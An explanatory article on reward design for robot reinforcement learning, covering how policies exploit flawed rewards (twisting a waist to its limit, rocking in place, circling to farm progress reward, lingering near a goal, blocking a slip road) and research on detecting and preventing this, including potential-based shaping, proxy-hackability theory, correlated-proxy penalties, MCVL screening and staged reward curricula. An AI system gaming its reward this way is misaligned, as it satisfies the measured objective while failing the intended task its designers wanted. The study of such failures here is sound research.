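Even the wider bell gives a stationary robot little reason to start moving. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s and a σ of 0.5, standing still earns 0.02 and creeping at 0.2 m/s earns 0.08. If moving risks a fall, that gain may well be too small to matter, which is consistent with some robots in *Light-Loco-Parkour* halting in front of stepping stones. The paper adds a bonus that a robot receives in full at any speed from 0.3 to 1.5 times the command, even if it crosses slowly. The bonus has a weight of 1.5, compared with 2 for exact velocity tracking. A reward for reaching a position is a more common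 remedy, but this robot could not track its position.

### Leaving a joint out of the reward

A joint's position affects the reward indirectly even when no reward term includes it, for example by making balance slightly easier. If the reward keeps rising as the joint turns in one direction, it is highest at the joint's limit.

This happened to the waist of Bora's humanoid. Its reward settings for rough terrain came from a robot that turns by rotating its hips. Bora's robot could not rotate its hips, so he removed the penalty on waist rotation to let it turn. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step of the test.

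The policy with the twisted waist did better than the corrected one on every number that Bora logged. It earned a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy. The two rewards may not be strictly comparable, since the corrected policy also has to satisfy a waist term, but the fall rates also favor the twisted policy. Because no reward term encoded the expected posture, the training statistics didn't reveal the twist, and a designer could have found it only by watching the robot or plotting its joint angles.

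A mild penalty, μ(q − q₀)², on the distance between the joint's angle q and its rest angle q₀ is enough to prevent this. Suppose twisting the waist earns 0.1 points per radian. The joint then settles where the benefit and the penalty balance, at 0.1/(2μ) radians from rest. With μ = 0.5, that is 0.1 radians, or about 6°. With μ below 0.064, the balance point lies beyond the joint's 45° limit, so the waist twists to the limit again. The designer probably doesn't know how large a benefit the penalty has to outweigh, although a small weight may be enough if the benefit is slight.

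Bora eventually added a bell-shaped reward for matching a target waist angle instead. During training, the target was zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40°) in either direction. In a later replay, an early version of the policy kept the waist between 28° and 36° when the command was 34°. Bora's rule is that every powered joint should have either a penalty or a target in the reward, as well as some protection near its limits.

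### Paying too much for one part of the job

A reward term can describe a real part of the task and still produce the wrong behavior if the policy can easily earn it without doing the rest. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a 25 cm robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine from the film *Interstellar*. The robot has four side-by-side legs that swing at the hip and change length. It can roll with its legs spread like the spokes of a wheel.

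In simulation, a robot trained with PPO learned to walk from a reward for forward progress and staying upright, minus penalties for energy, large actions and joint limits. A reward for angular velocity was then added to get it to roll. When that reward dominated, the robot rocked in place, rotating a lot without travelling. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, it hopped like a frog and twisted towards the goal.

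Rolling produces both rotation and travel, but a robot rewarded for both can sometimes earn more by rocking in place. The physical robot rolled at about 0.51 m/s on legs 0.124 m long, or roughly 4.1 radians per second. Suppose it could rock back and forth in place at an average of 5 radians per second, and the reward is forward speed plus k times the rate of rotation in either direction. Rolling earns 0.51 + 4.1k and rocking earns 5k, so rocking earns more once k exceeds about 0.57. Counting backward rotation as negative would help in this example because the two halves of each rocking movement would cancel.

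Sripada and Warrier could not produce proper rolling by tuning the reward, which is the natural first response. They succeeded after locking the outer hip joints at 90°, which held the legs in a wheel shape. The learned motion then closely matched the rolling gait they had derived from mechanics. This fix prevents the unwanted behaviours by restricting how the robot can move, so the designer must already know roughly what the right motion looks like. It would have been little help in finding new gaits, which was another aim of the project.

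Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger in robot football. A designer adds a reward for touching the ball because goals are rare at first, and the touches end up worth more than the goals. If each step with the ball earns 0.1 points and a goal earns 10 and ends the episode, a player that keeps the ball for more than 100 steps and never shoots earns more than one that scores immediately (ignoring discounting).

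### Collecting progress in circles

A policy rewarded for getting closer to a goal can collect reward without reaching it if moving away isn't penalised. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded the rider for progress towards the goal and did not penalise riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the result, in which the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 m. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

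A policy can also collect reward repeatedly for the same progress if that progress can be undone without penalty. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the video game StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recharge. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units.

A small open-source walking robot, osrbot, had a different circling problem. Its *Design Notes* explain that a reward based only on speed in the direction the robot is facing is the same for walking in a line as for walking in a circle at the same speed. The project added a penalty on turning. Measuring speed towards a fixed point would also distinguish the two, provided the robot knows where it is.

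Extra rewards that guide a learner towards a task are known as shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which of them leave the best policy unchanged in general. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

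F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The potentials between the first and last states are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the final state has a potential of zero or is so far in the future that discounting has removed its potential. This total depends only on where the robot started, so no route can increase it, and the original reward alone decides which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

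Suppose a bicycle starts 80 m from its goal and covers 1 m per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. One policy rides straight to the goal. Another loops forever, riding 50 m towards the goal and 50 m back. A third never moves. These are their discounted totals under three shaping rewards, with no bonus for reaching the goal.

| Shaping reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth | Standing still |
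|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per metre closer, nothing for moving away | 55.2 | 62.3 | 0 |
| +1 per metre closer, −1 per metre farther | 55.2 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Potential-based, Φ = minus distance | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Under the first reward, riding back and forth earns more than reaching the goal, much as circling did for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Under the third, standing still earns 80 points (0.8 per step), but every other policy also earns 80, so even a small bonus for arriving makes the direct ride the best of the three.

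The second reward is the one robot designers commonly use, and it comes close to the potential-based form. It is the plain difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. The two differ by a small amount at each step:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is neutral, so the guarantee fails only because of the last term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′). When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this term is a penalty for being far away, 0.8 points per step at 80 m. Going back and forth still earns something, because the loss on the way back comes later than the gain and is discounted more. The amount is tiny for short movements. Moving 1 m forward and back forever earns a total of 0.5 points.

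The leftover term matters more when the task competes with behaviour terms. A careful rider that takes 120 steps to cover the 80 m earns 46.7 points under the plain difference, 8.5 fewer than one that takes 80 steps. Under the potential-based form, both earn 80. The plain difference therefore adds a preference for speed that the designer may not have intended and that a smoothness term has to outweigh. If speed is part of the job, the preference is harmless or even useful.

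The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several standard algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting the learner with estimates of future reward that already include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that helps if it is good, and experience can correct it if it is not.

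The benefit of potential-based shaping seems modest on robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping for a simulated running humanoid and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights, which could save a designer a lot of tuning. The paper also notes that most successful robot learning has used ordinary shaping, which does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

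Potential-based shaping cannot make an energy or smoothness penalty safe, because the penalty is meant to change which policy is best and potential-based rewards never do. A designer can use shaping to guide the robot toward the goal, but still has to decide how heavily to penalize movement relative to the reward for reaching it.

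## Is the exploit the best policy under the reward, or a failure to find a better one?

A robot that idles or circles may have found the policy with the highest return, or it may have failed to find a better one. A designer can tell which by comparing the exploit with a policy that does the job acceptably. The designer runs both for many episodes and scores them on the same full reward, with the same discount factor and the same rules for ending an episode.

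If the exploit has a higher return than the intended behaviour, the reward is wrong and needs rewriting. If it has a lower return, the reward may be sound, but training has missed a policy that scores better under it and needs better exploration.

The good policy can come from a hand-written controller, a human operator or training on the task terms alone. If it scores below the exploit, that counts against the reward only if the policy is about as good as the robot can manage. A robot trained only to arrive, for example, may drive so jerkily that it scores below an idle one, although a smoother driver would score above both. Even a good policy that outscores the exploit doesn't prove the reward is sound, because another exploit that nobody has found yet might score higher than both.

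In 2024, Freitag and colleagues added a penalty on large actions, with a weight of 1, to finger-spin, a benchmark in which a simulated finger has to keep a hinged object turning. SAC scored −118 when it trained on the full reward from the start, and 630 on the same reward when it learned the task first. The first result was a failure of exploration, because a much better policy existed. By contrast, better training could not fix the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues found to favour crashing halfway over staying parked.

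### Would the mobile robot earn more by lingering?

Like the stair-climbing robot, the Chalmers mobile robot can collect rewards at every step until it arrives, so it might earn more by staying near its goal than by reaching it. The published rewards are enough for a rough illustrative calculation, which does not come from either paper.

In the 2024 version, the goal bonus is 100 points, and each of the three behaviour terms adds at most 1 point per step before the weight w. Suppose the robot could arrive at step 100 of 300. By arriving, it gives up 200 more steps of behaviour reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, one point per step over those 200 steps is worth

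1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 86.6

points at step 100. The robot therefore gives up at most 3w × 86.6, or about 260w points, in return for 100. Once w exceeds about 0.38, lingering could pay more. Four of the eight weights that the group tested (0.4, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) are above this threshold.

In 2026, Freitag and colleagues cut the bonus to 10 points and halved the behaviour terms, which together add at most 1.5w per step. The paper states a discount factor of 0.99 only for a different benchmark. If this benchmark used 0.99 too, the robot gives up at most 130w points to collect the 10-point bonus, and the threshold weight falls to about 0.08. All three nonzero weights tested (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) are above that threshold.

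These thresholds assume that lingering earns the maximum possible reward, but the robot may be unable to keep all three terms at their maximum. The maximum of the path-keeping term is also uncertain, because that term can never exceed 0 if the only error in its formula is a missing minus sign. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the robot can achieve.

| Behaviour while lingering | Points per step before weighting | Threshold for w, 2024 | Threshold for w, 2026 |
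|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms at 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Speed and smoothness at 1, path keeping at 0 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Standing still on the path, path keeping at 1 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.22 |

Standing still would not have been worthwhile at any weight tested in 2024, but driving in a small circle could come much closer to the maximum reward. The smoothness term penalises acceleration, and a robot that circles at a constant speed and turning rate needs almost none. It could earn nearly the maximum reward for speed and smoothness and lose a little for leaving the path, as long as it had room and no obstacle came near.

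A designer can work out how large the bonus has to be. Let B be the bonus and b the most that the behaviour terms can add in one step, after weighting. Arriving one step later costs the robot (1 − γ)B, because of discounting, and earns it at most b. Delay therefore cannot pay if

B ≥ b / (1 − γ)

This rule requires a bonus of at least 300 for the 2024 reward at w = 1, and at least 112.5 for the 2026 reward at w = 0.75, where the actual bonus is 10. The rule is slightly stricter than the thresholds in the table because it also covers a robot that lingers and then enters the goal just before time runs out.

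This bonus normally stays at 10 throughout training, but in one experiment in the 2026 paper, Freitag and colleagues treated it as one of the task terms, which the second stage of training multiplies by 1 − w. With w at 0.5, the bonus fell to 5 when the behaviour terms were added. SAC then had trouble learning the task over three seeds. They concluded that optimising the behaviour terms alone had become the better policy, and called the resulting reward ill-defined.

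Their diagnosis is plausible, but the standard version may have the same problem. At w = 0.5, lingering for 200 steps could earn up to 65 points, far more than either bonus. The robots trained with a bonus of 10 may have reached the goal because lingering earns much less in practice, or because training never found a good way to linger. Scoring a circling robot on the full reward would show which explanation is right.

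### Why almost any error in a reward can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise one reward in place of another. They call the reward used in training the proxy and the reward that captures what the designer wants the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

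where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot never gains proxy points by doing less cleaning overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

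Whether small errors in the values are harmless depends on their size. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, with the kitchen worth 2, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy wrongly gives a higher score for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. But if the policy can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. This is still true if we consider only policies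 close to the best one, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The reason is that return is a weighted sum, as in the earlier calculation with reward weights. Suppose the right weight on smoothness is 1.1 and the designer uses 1. A small change in behaviour that gains 1.05 task points and loses 1 smoothness point raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.05. When behaviour can vary continuously, some such change nearly always exists. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it does not change the ranking of policies.

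By this standard, almost every hand-tuned robot reward is hackable, so the label is little help in predicting whether a particular robot will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. A weight that is 10% too low may only make the robot's motion slightly less smooth. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, unlike most robot tasks. Still, the result is a reason for designers not to expect to find a reward with no errors to exploit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation or not optimising a reward at all.

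### When a better optimiser does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often a wrong reward does harm and whether the harm is greater with more capable learners. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied the learner's ability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which differed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task.

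Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic task, the true reward was for low commuting time and the proxy was for high average speed. A car controlled by a small network merged onto the motorway, slowing the traffic slightly. Under larger networks, the car stopped on the slip road, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving but left its own passengers stuck.

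This is a reward failure by the two-policy test, because the blocking car earned more proxy reward than the merging one. The small networks did better on the intended task only because they did not find the exploit, so a designer who tested the reward with a small network would have missed the problem.

The nine proxies also suggest that some errors are more dangerous than others. Four had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these, which penalised lane changes too little, led to a fall in true reward as networks grew. Four of the other five also led to a fall, and these replaced a term, omitted one, or measured one in only part of the road network. This is mildly reassuring for robot designers, whose most common difficulty is choosing weights. But nine cases are few, and the researchers chose the size of each error. One of the weightings that seemed harmless, too low a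 penalty on jerky movement in Riverraid, also caused a problem in a different test, where longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The networks in this study were small and are now several years old, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are of historical interest. Comparing weak and strong learners on one fixed reward is still a useful experimental design for robots, and it is easy to do in simulation.

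### Measuring hacking against a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gave a less demanding definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

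In the traffic example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as people drive normally. The correlation no longer holds when a car blocks the slip road, which human drivers rarely do. A reward can therefore look good on ordinary behaviour and fail on the unusual behaviour that a policy learns in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how far true reward can fall when a policy visits similar states and actions to the base policy. This leads to a training objective with a penalty for straying:

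proxy return − λ√χ²

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. λ is 0.87σ at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14σ at 0.99, so a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs less regularization.

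The following scores are medians over five seeds, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| True reward | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Policies optimised on the proxy without a penalty did very badly, but adding the penalty produced policies that beat the base policy on all three tasks and came close to the best result on two. These scores are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, which a designer would struggle to find without access to the true reward.

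A simpler penalty that compares only the chosen actions, not the states they lead to, was less reliable and gave no real improvement over the base policy in the insulin or pandemic tasks. Slightly smaller insulin doses look similar to the base policy's at any one moment, but over time they can move a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Small differences like these could also build up on a robot that makes many small corrections every second.

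*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) goes further and trains policies against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the environments tested, these policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. The worst-case reward has no lower bound in states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward there.

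That is a problem for a robot learning from scratch. If its base policy has never reached the goal, a penalty for unfamiliar states discourages reaching the goal as well as exploiting the reward. These methods suit a robot that already has an acceptable controller and needs to improve on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead changes the reward itself, and uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward is not hackable.

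### Screening what the robot learns from

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to block exploits by controlling which experiences enter the training data. Their method, MCVL, works with algorithms that reuse stored data, such as TD3. It starts with exploit-free experiences, from which it learns to predict rewards. It then screens each new step before adding it to the training data.

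1. MCVL compares the observed reward with the predicted one. If they are close, it stores the step as usual.
2. If they differ, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the new step and the other does not.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current reward predictor and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison.
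4. If learning from the step would lower the score, MCVL discards the step and restarts the episode. Otherwise it stores the step.

MCVL compares two scores based on what the learner valued before it saw the surprising reward. If each score is always within ε of the true return, the comparison can be off by at most 2ε, so MCVL rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than that, though ε is unknown in practice.

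One test used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its tip to a target with little effort. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden exploit that gave 50 extra points for keeping the tip in one small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements rarely trigger it, so data from a random policy could serve as the exploit-free set. Plain TD3 found the bonus whenever a target lay inside the region, and then pursued it. TD3 with MCVL filtered out those steps and did about as well at the real task as a learner trained on the true reward.

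In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner normally earns reward for speed, minus a penalty for effort. The modified version imitates a faulty speed sensor by adding a bonus when the runner moves faster than 6 m/s with its front tip close to the ground. The bonus grows as the tip drops. Plain TD3 exploited the fault. With MCVL, average performance over ten seeds was slightly below that of the learner trained on the true reward, but the difference could be due to chance. MCVL's screening raised the training time per seed from 65 to 272 minutes on HalfCheetah and from 75 to 135 minutes on Reacher.

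A simpler method did almost as well as MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues fitted the reward predictor to the random data, froze it, and trained TD3 on its predictions without screening. This also matched training on the true reward in Reacher and HalfCheetah, and in five of the seven tasks overall. The simpler method failed badly in a small grid world where the frozen predictor was inaccurate. The two robot tasks therefore show that MCVL can avoid these exploits, but not that its computationally demanding screening step is necessary. MCVL also scored policies in the exact simulator, which a physical robot does not have.

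Opryshko and colleagues also applied a form of the two-policy test to the penalty for straying from a trusted policy. In four grid worlds, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the exploit and the cautious starting policy. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit often also ruled out the policy trained on the true reward. In one world, no strength worked in any of ten seeds. In the other three, the share of seeds with a workable strength ranged from none to all, depending on how they built the policies and measured the distance between them.

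MCVL works only when exploits bring surprising rewards. The mobile robot's behaviour terms bring no surprise, because the robot earns points for speed and smoothness from its first random movements. The predictor would probably learn those terms accurately, so lingering near the goal would pass the first check. Even a full comparison would favour lingering if the learned scores were higher for it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of the CoastRunners boat. If the predictor has learned to assign reward to the targets that the boat keeps collecting, MCVL will not reject a policy that circles to collect them.

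### Avoiding an exploit without repairing the reward

In Reacher and HalfCheetah, MCVL succeeds by leaving available reward uncollected. The task benefits, but the reward still favours the exploit.

Staged training may sometimes help a robot in the same way. In 2024, staged SAC kept its high success rate on the mobile robot even at weights well above 0.38, where lingering could start to earn more reward than arriving. If lingering does earn more at those weights, the robot kept arriving because training did not find the higher-reward policy. On finger-spin, by contrast, learning the task first also raised the full reward, so staged training there was better at optimising the reward the designer had written.

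The 2026 results with TD3 suggest that the mobile robot's exploit may be the best policy under the reward. Training on the full reward from the start gave a slightly higher average reward than staged training, but an equal or lower success rate. Freitag and colleagues attribute the difference in reward largely to smaller actions and slightly longer episodes. The evidence is weak, because there were only three seeds and the staged runs varied widely at the highest weight. Comparing discounted returns would be more informative than comparing average rewards, since the episodes differ in length.

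If a method works by keeping training from finding an exploit, the designer has to test again after changing the network, the algorithm or the length of training. Pan and colleagues' merging car behaved well until they used a larger network. Automatic tuning that selects policies by total reward adds another risk, because it will select any run that finds the exploit. For the mobile robot, a bonus of at least b/(1 − γ) would make prompt arrival worth more than lingering under any training algorithm, although the robot would still have to learn how to get there.

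## Does training on the task first and adding the behaviour terms later work?

If a robot idles even though a better policy exists under its reward, its training has to change. One option is a reward curriculum, which leaves out the behaviour terms until the robot can do its job and then adds them. Freitag and colleagues developed a two-stage version and tested it in simulation on standard control problems, a robot arm and the Chalmers mobile robot. It helped greatly on a few tasks where ordinary training had produced a policy that barely moved. On most of the other tasks, the differences were small or could be due to chance.

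Freitag and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2024 and presented a revised paper at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in 2025. In 2026 the group changed the reward formula and the rule for switching stages, and added the robot arm.

### How the two stages work

The 2026 version trains on

r = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux

where r_base is the task part of the reward and r_aux is the behaviour part.

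1. Training starts with w = 0, so only the task terms count. The program stores both parts of the reward for every step.
2. A switching rule checks whether the policy has learned the task or stopped improving.
3. After the switch, w rises gradually from 0 to its target. The group settled on a straight-line rise over 200,000 steps.
4. Training continues at the target weight until the step budget runs out.

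The 2025 paper used the formula r_base + w · r_aux, and w jumped to its final value at the switch. Its weights are therefore not directly comparable with those in the 2026 paper. The task and behaviour parts count equally at a weight of 1 in the 2025 paper and at 0.5 in the 2026 paper. At a weight of 0.75 in the 2026 paper, the behaviour part counts three times as much as the task part.

The staged runs and the baseline, which trains on the full reward from the start, each train for 2 million steps on the control problems and 1 million on the mobile robot. The staged policy therefore trains on the full reward for fewer steps. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), on electric vehicles, uses the same order, keeping the weight on energy at zero until the last of five training phases.

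### Why the order should matter

The control problems come from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a widely used benchmark of simulated bodies with tasks such as balancing a pole, running and swimming to a target. Nearly all the rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is close to 1,000. Tassa and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the tasks until they found no exploits, so the original rewards are a fairly safe choice for r_base.

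Freitag and colleagues penalised the size of the actions, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Uniformly random actions in that range have an average size of 0.5, so with a penalty weight of 1, an untrained policy loses about 0.5 points per step. It can reduce this loss immediately by moving less. In finger-spin, random movements rarely keep the object turning, so they earn little task reward. As the movements shrink, the finger touches the object less often, and the policy is even less likely to discover the task reward.

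The published scores suggest that this happened to the TD3 baseline. TD3 adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action while it collects data. The noise averages about 0.08 in size, so a policy that always outputs zero would lose about 80 points over an episode at a weight of 1. On finger-spin, Freitag and colleagues report a score of −80 for TD3 at both training weights, with a standard deviation of 1 over four seeds. On cheetah-run, in which a two-legged body earns reward for running speed, TD3 scored −77. Both scores are close to what a policy that always outputs zero would get.

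(This calculation uses the preprint's formula, which averages the penalty over the motors and scores every policy at a weight of 1. The workshop paper adds the penalties up and gives a scoring weight of 0.5, but prints the same scores. With cheetah-run's six motors, that formula would put a motionless policy at about −240, so the preprint's description seems to be the right one.)

If the penalty is added after a policy has learned to spin the object, stopping would lower the policy's score because it would lose the task reward. Small changes that cut wasted effort would raise the score, so training can make the motion more efficient without having to rediscover the task.

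### Deciding when to switch

The penalties need to be added after the policy has learned some of the task, but early enough to leave time for it to learn efficient motion. The 2026 study compares three automatic rules for deciding when to add them.

The "actor fit" rule, the only switching rule in the 2025 paper, monitors the loss used to train the policy. For TD3, this loss is the negative of the critic's estimate of the return from the policy's own actions. Training switches when the loss has stayed below a threshold for 20,000 steps. In practice, the rule is a threshold on expected task return, although Freitag and colleagues describe the loss as a measure of how well the policy optimises the critic.

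The same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on the discount factor. On the control problems it was −50 for both algorithms. SAC used a discount factor of 0.99, which caps the discounted return at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so it switched only once its predicted return reached about half the maximum. TD3 used 0.999, which caps the return at 1,000, so it needed only about 5%. Staged SAC accordingly switched later on walker-run, a harder running task, after about 500,000 steps compared with about 280,000 for staged TD3.

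The second rule switches when the task reward itself passes a set level. The third switches when training results plateau. It fits a straight line to recent results, using a method that limits the influence of outliers, and checks whether the slope is close to zero.

On a hard task, the agent may never reach the threshold for adding the behaviour terms. In 2025, none of the staged SAC runs on fish-swim, in which a simulated fish has to reach a target, ever switched. They trained on the task terms alone for 2 million steps, but their scores included a penalty for effort, which they had never been trained to reduce. At the lower weight they scored −314, compared with −26 for ordinary SAC. Most or all of the staged SAC runs on finger-turn-hard, in which a finger has to turn an object to a small target, also never switched.

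A plateau rule can trigger the switch even if the policy has stopped improving while still performing poorly. The group adopted the rule in 2026 because its settings do not depend on the task or the algorithm. In that year's results, staged SAC scored slightly higher than ordinary SAC on fish-swim (0.48 against 0.47) and finger-turn-hard (0.56 against 0.54). Other settings changed too, so the new rule may not fully explain these results.

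The rule could also add the penalties too early, just before a breakthrough, because a policy that has stalled briefly looks the same as one that has finished learning.

### Rescoring old experience

SAC and TD3 reuse past steps stored in a replay buffer, which held up to a million steps in these experiments. The buffer keeps the two parts of the reward separate, so the program can compute the total with the current weight whenever it draws a sample.

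If a stored step has a task reward of 0.6 and a behaviour reward of −0.8, its total reward under the 2026 formula is 0.6 at w = 0, 0.25 at w = 0.25 and −0.1 at w = 0.5.

Rescoring corrects the stored rewards but not the critic, which still estimates returns under the old reward at the moment of the switch and needs many updates to adjust. Lee warns that abrupt changes in a reward curriculum shift the critic's training targets, and can open loopholes or leave the policy optimised for the intermediate reward. Raising w gradually makes each shift smaller.

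The two-part store also cannot help when something other than the reward weights changes between stages. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater robot to follow a short pipeline, then a long one. The robot does not observe the pipeline's total length, so the same observed position can earn different rewards in the two stages. The paper therefore turns the curriculum off for SAC and TD3. Recomputing a weighted sum would not fix this, because the observation would still lack the pipeline's length.

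### The first tests on control problems

The 2025 tests compared staged training with its baseline on 15 control problems, using two weights (0.5 and 1) and two algorithms. Each of the 60 comparisons covered four seeds. Freitag and colleagues conclude that staged training was equal or better in almost all cases.

The results in the paper's tables are more mixed. Staged training had the higher average in 36 comparisons and the lower one in 23, with one tie. The paper counts a difference as clear when the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages do not overlap. Eight comparisons meet that standard, and all eight favour staged training and are on finger-spin or walker-run.

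| Full-reward score, 2025 | TD3 | Staged TD3 | SAC | Staged SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-spin, w = 0.5 | −80 ± 1 | 501 ± 75 | −118 ± 2 | 545 ± 82 |
| Finger-spin, w = 1 | −80 ± 1 | 561 ± 74 | −118 ± 2 | 630 ± 55 |
| Walker-run, w = 0.5 | −3 ± 24 | 84 ± 57 | −15 ± 51 | 165 ± 35 |
| Walker-run, w = 1 | −61 ± 5 | 202 ± 126 | −103 ± 42 | 196 ± 45 |

The preprint also compares TD3 and staged TD3 at a weight of 0, where both stages use the same reward, so any difference between the two must come from chance. Their averages differed by more than 150 points on six of the 15 tasks, and by 290 on ball-in-cup, in which a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string. These policies had never trained with the penalty that the scoring applied, so their scores may vary more than most. Even so, a gain of 100 or 200 points on a single task is weak evidence that staging helps.

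Ball-in-cup also shows how one run can decide a comparison. At a weight of 1, staging raised SAC's average from 407 to 853 and lowered TD3's from 867 to 439. The averages and spreads would fit one complete failure and three good runs in each of the two low-scoring groups, the SAC baseline and staged TD3. One staged TD3 run never reached the second stage, and it is probably the one that failed. If so, it failed before the penalty was added, so the penalty was not the cause.

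The results on individual tasks fit the argument about exploration better than the overall count does. Staging brought clear gains on tasks that need large movements and that the algorithm could learn without the penalty. With most settings, it made little difference on cartpole-balance, which needs only small actions. It also made little difference on tasks that the algorithm could not learn in the first place.

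### The second round of tests

In 2026 the group tested 12 control problems, four robot-arm tasks, and the mobile robot, with three seeds each. The arm tasks use the ManiSkill3 simulator, which *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. ManiSkill3 runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor, which cuts training time for some tasks from hours to minutes.

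The group kept ManiSkill3's task rewards and added penalties for abrupt changes of action, changes in joint speed and large actions. It did not rescale these penalties to a common range. An arm with seven action values, each at half its maximum, would lose about 1.3 points per step from the large-action penalty alone. The effect of a weight of 0.25 therefore depends heavily on how vigorously the arm moves.

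The table shows the average reward on some of the tasks. The target weight was 0.5 for the control problems, 0.25 for the arm and 0.75 for the mobile robot. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | TD3 | Staged TD3 | SAC | Staged SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-spin | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Walker-run | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
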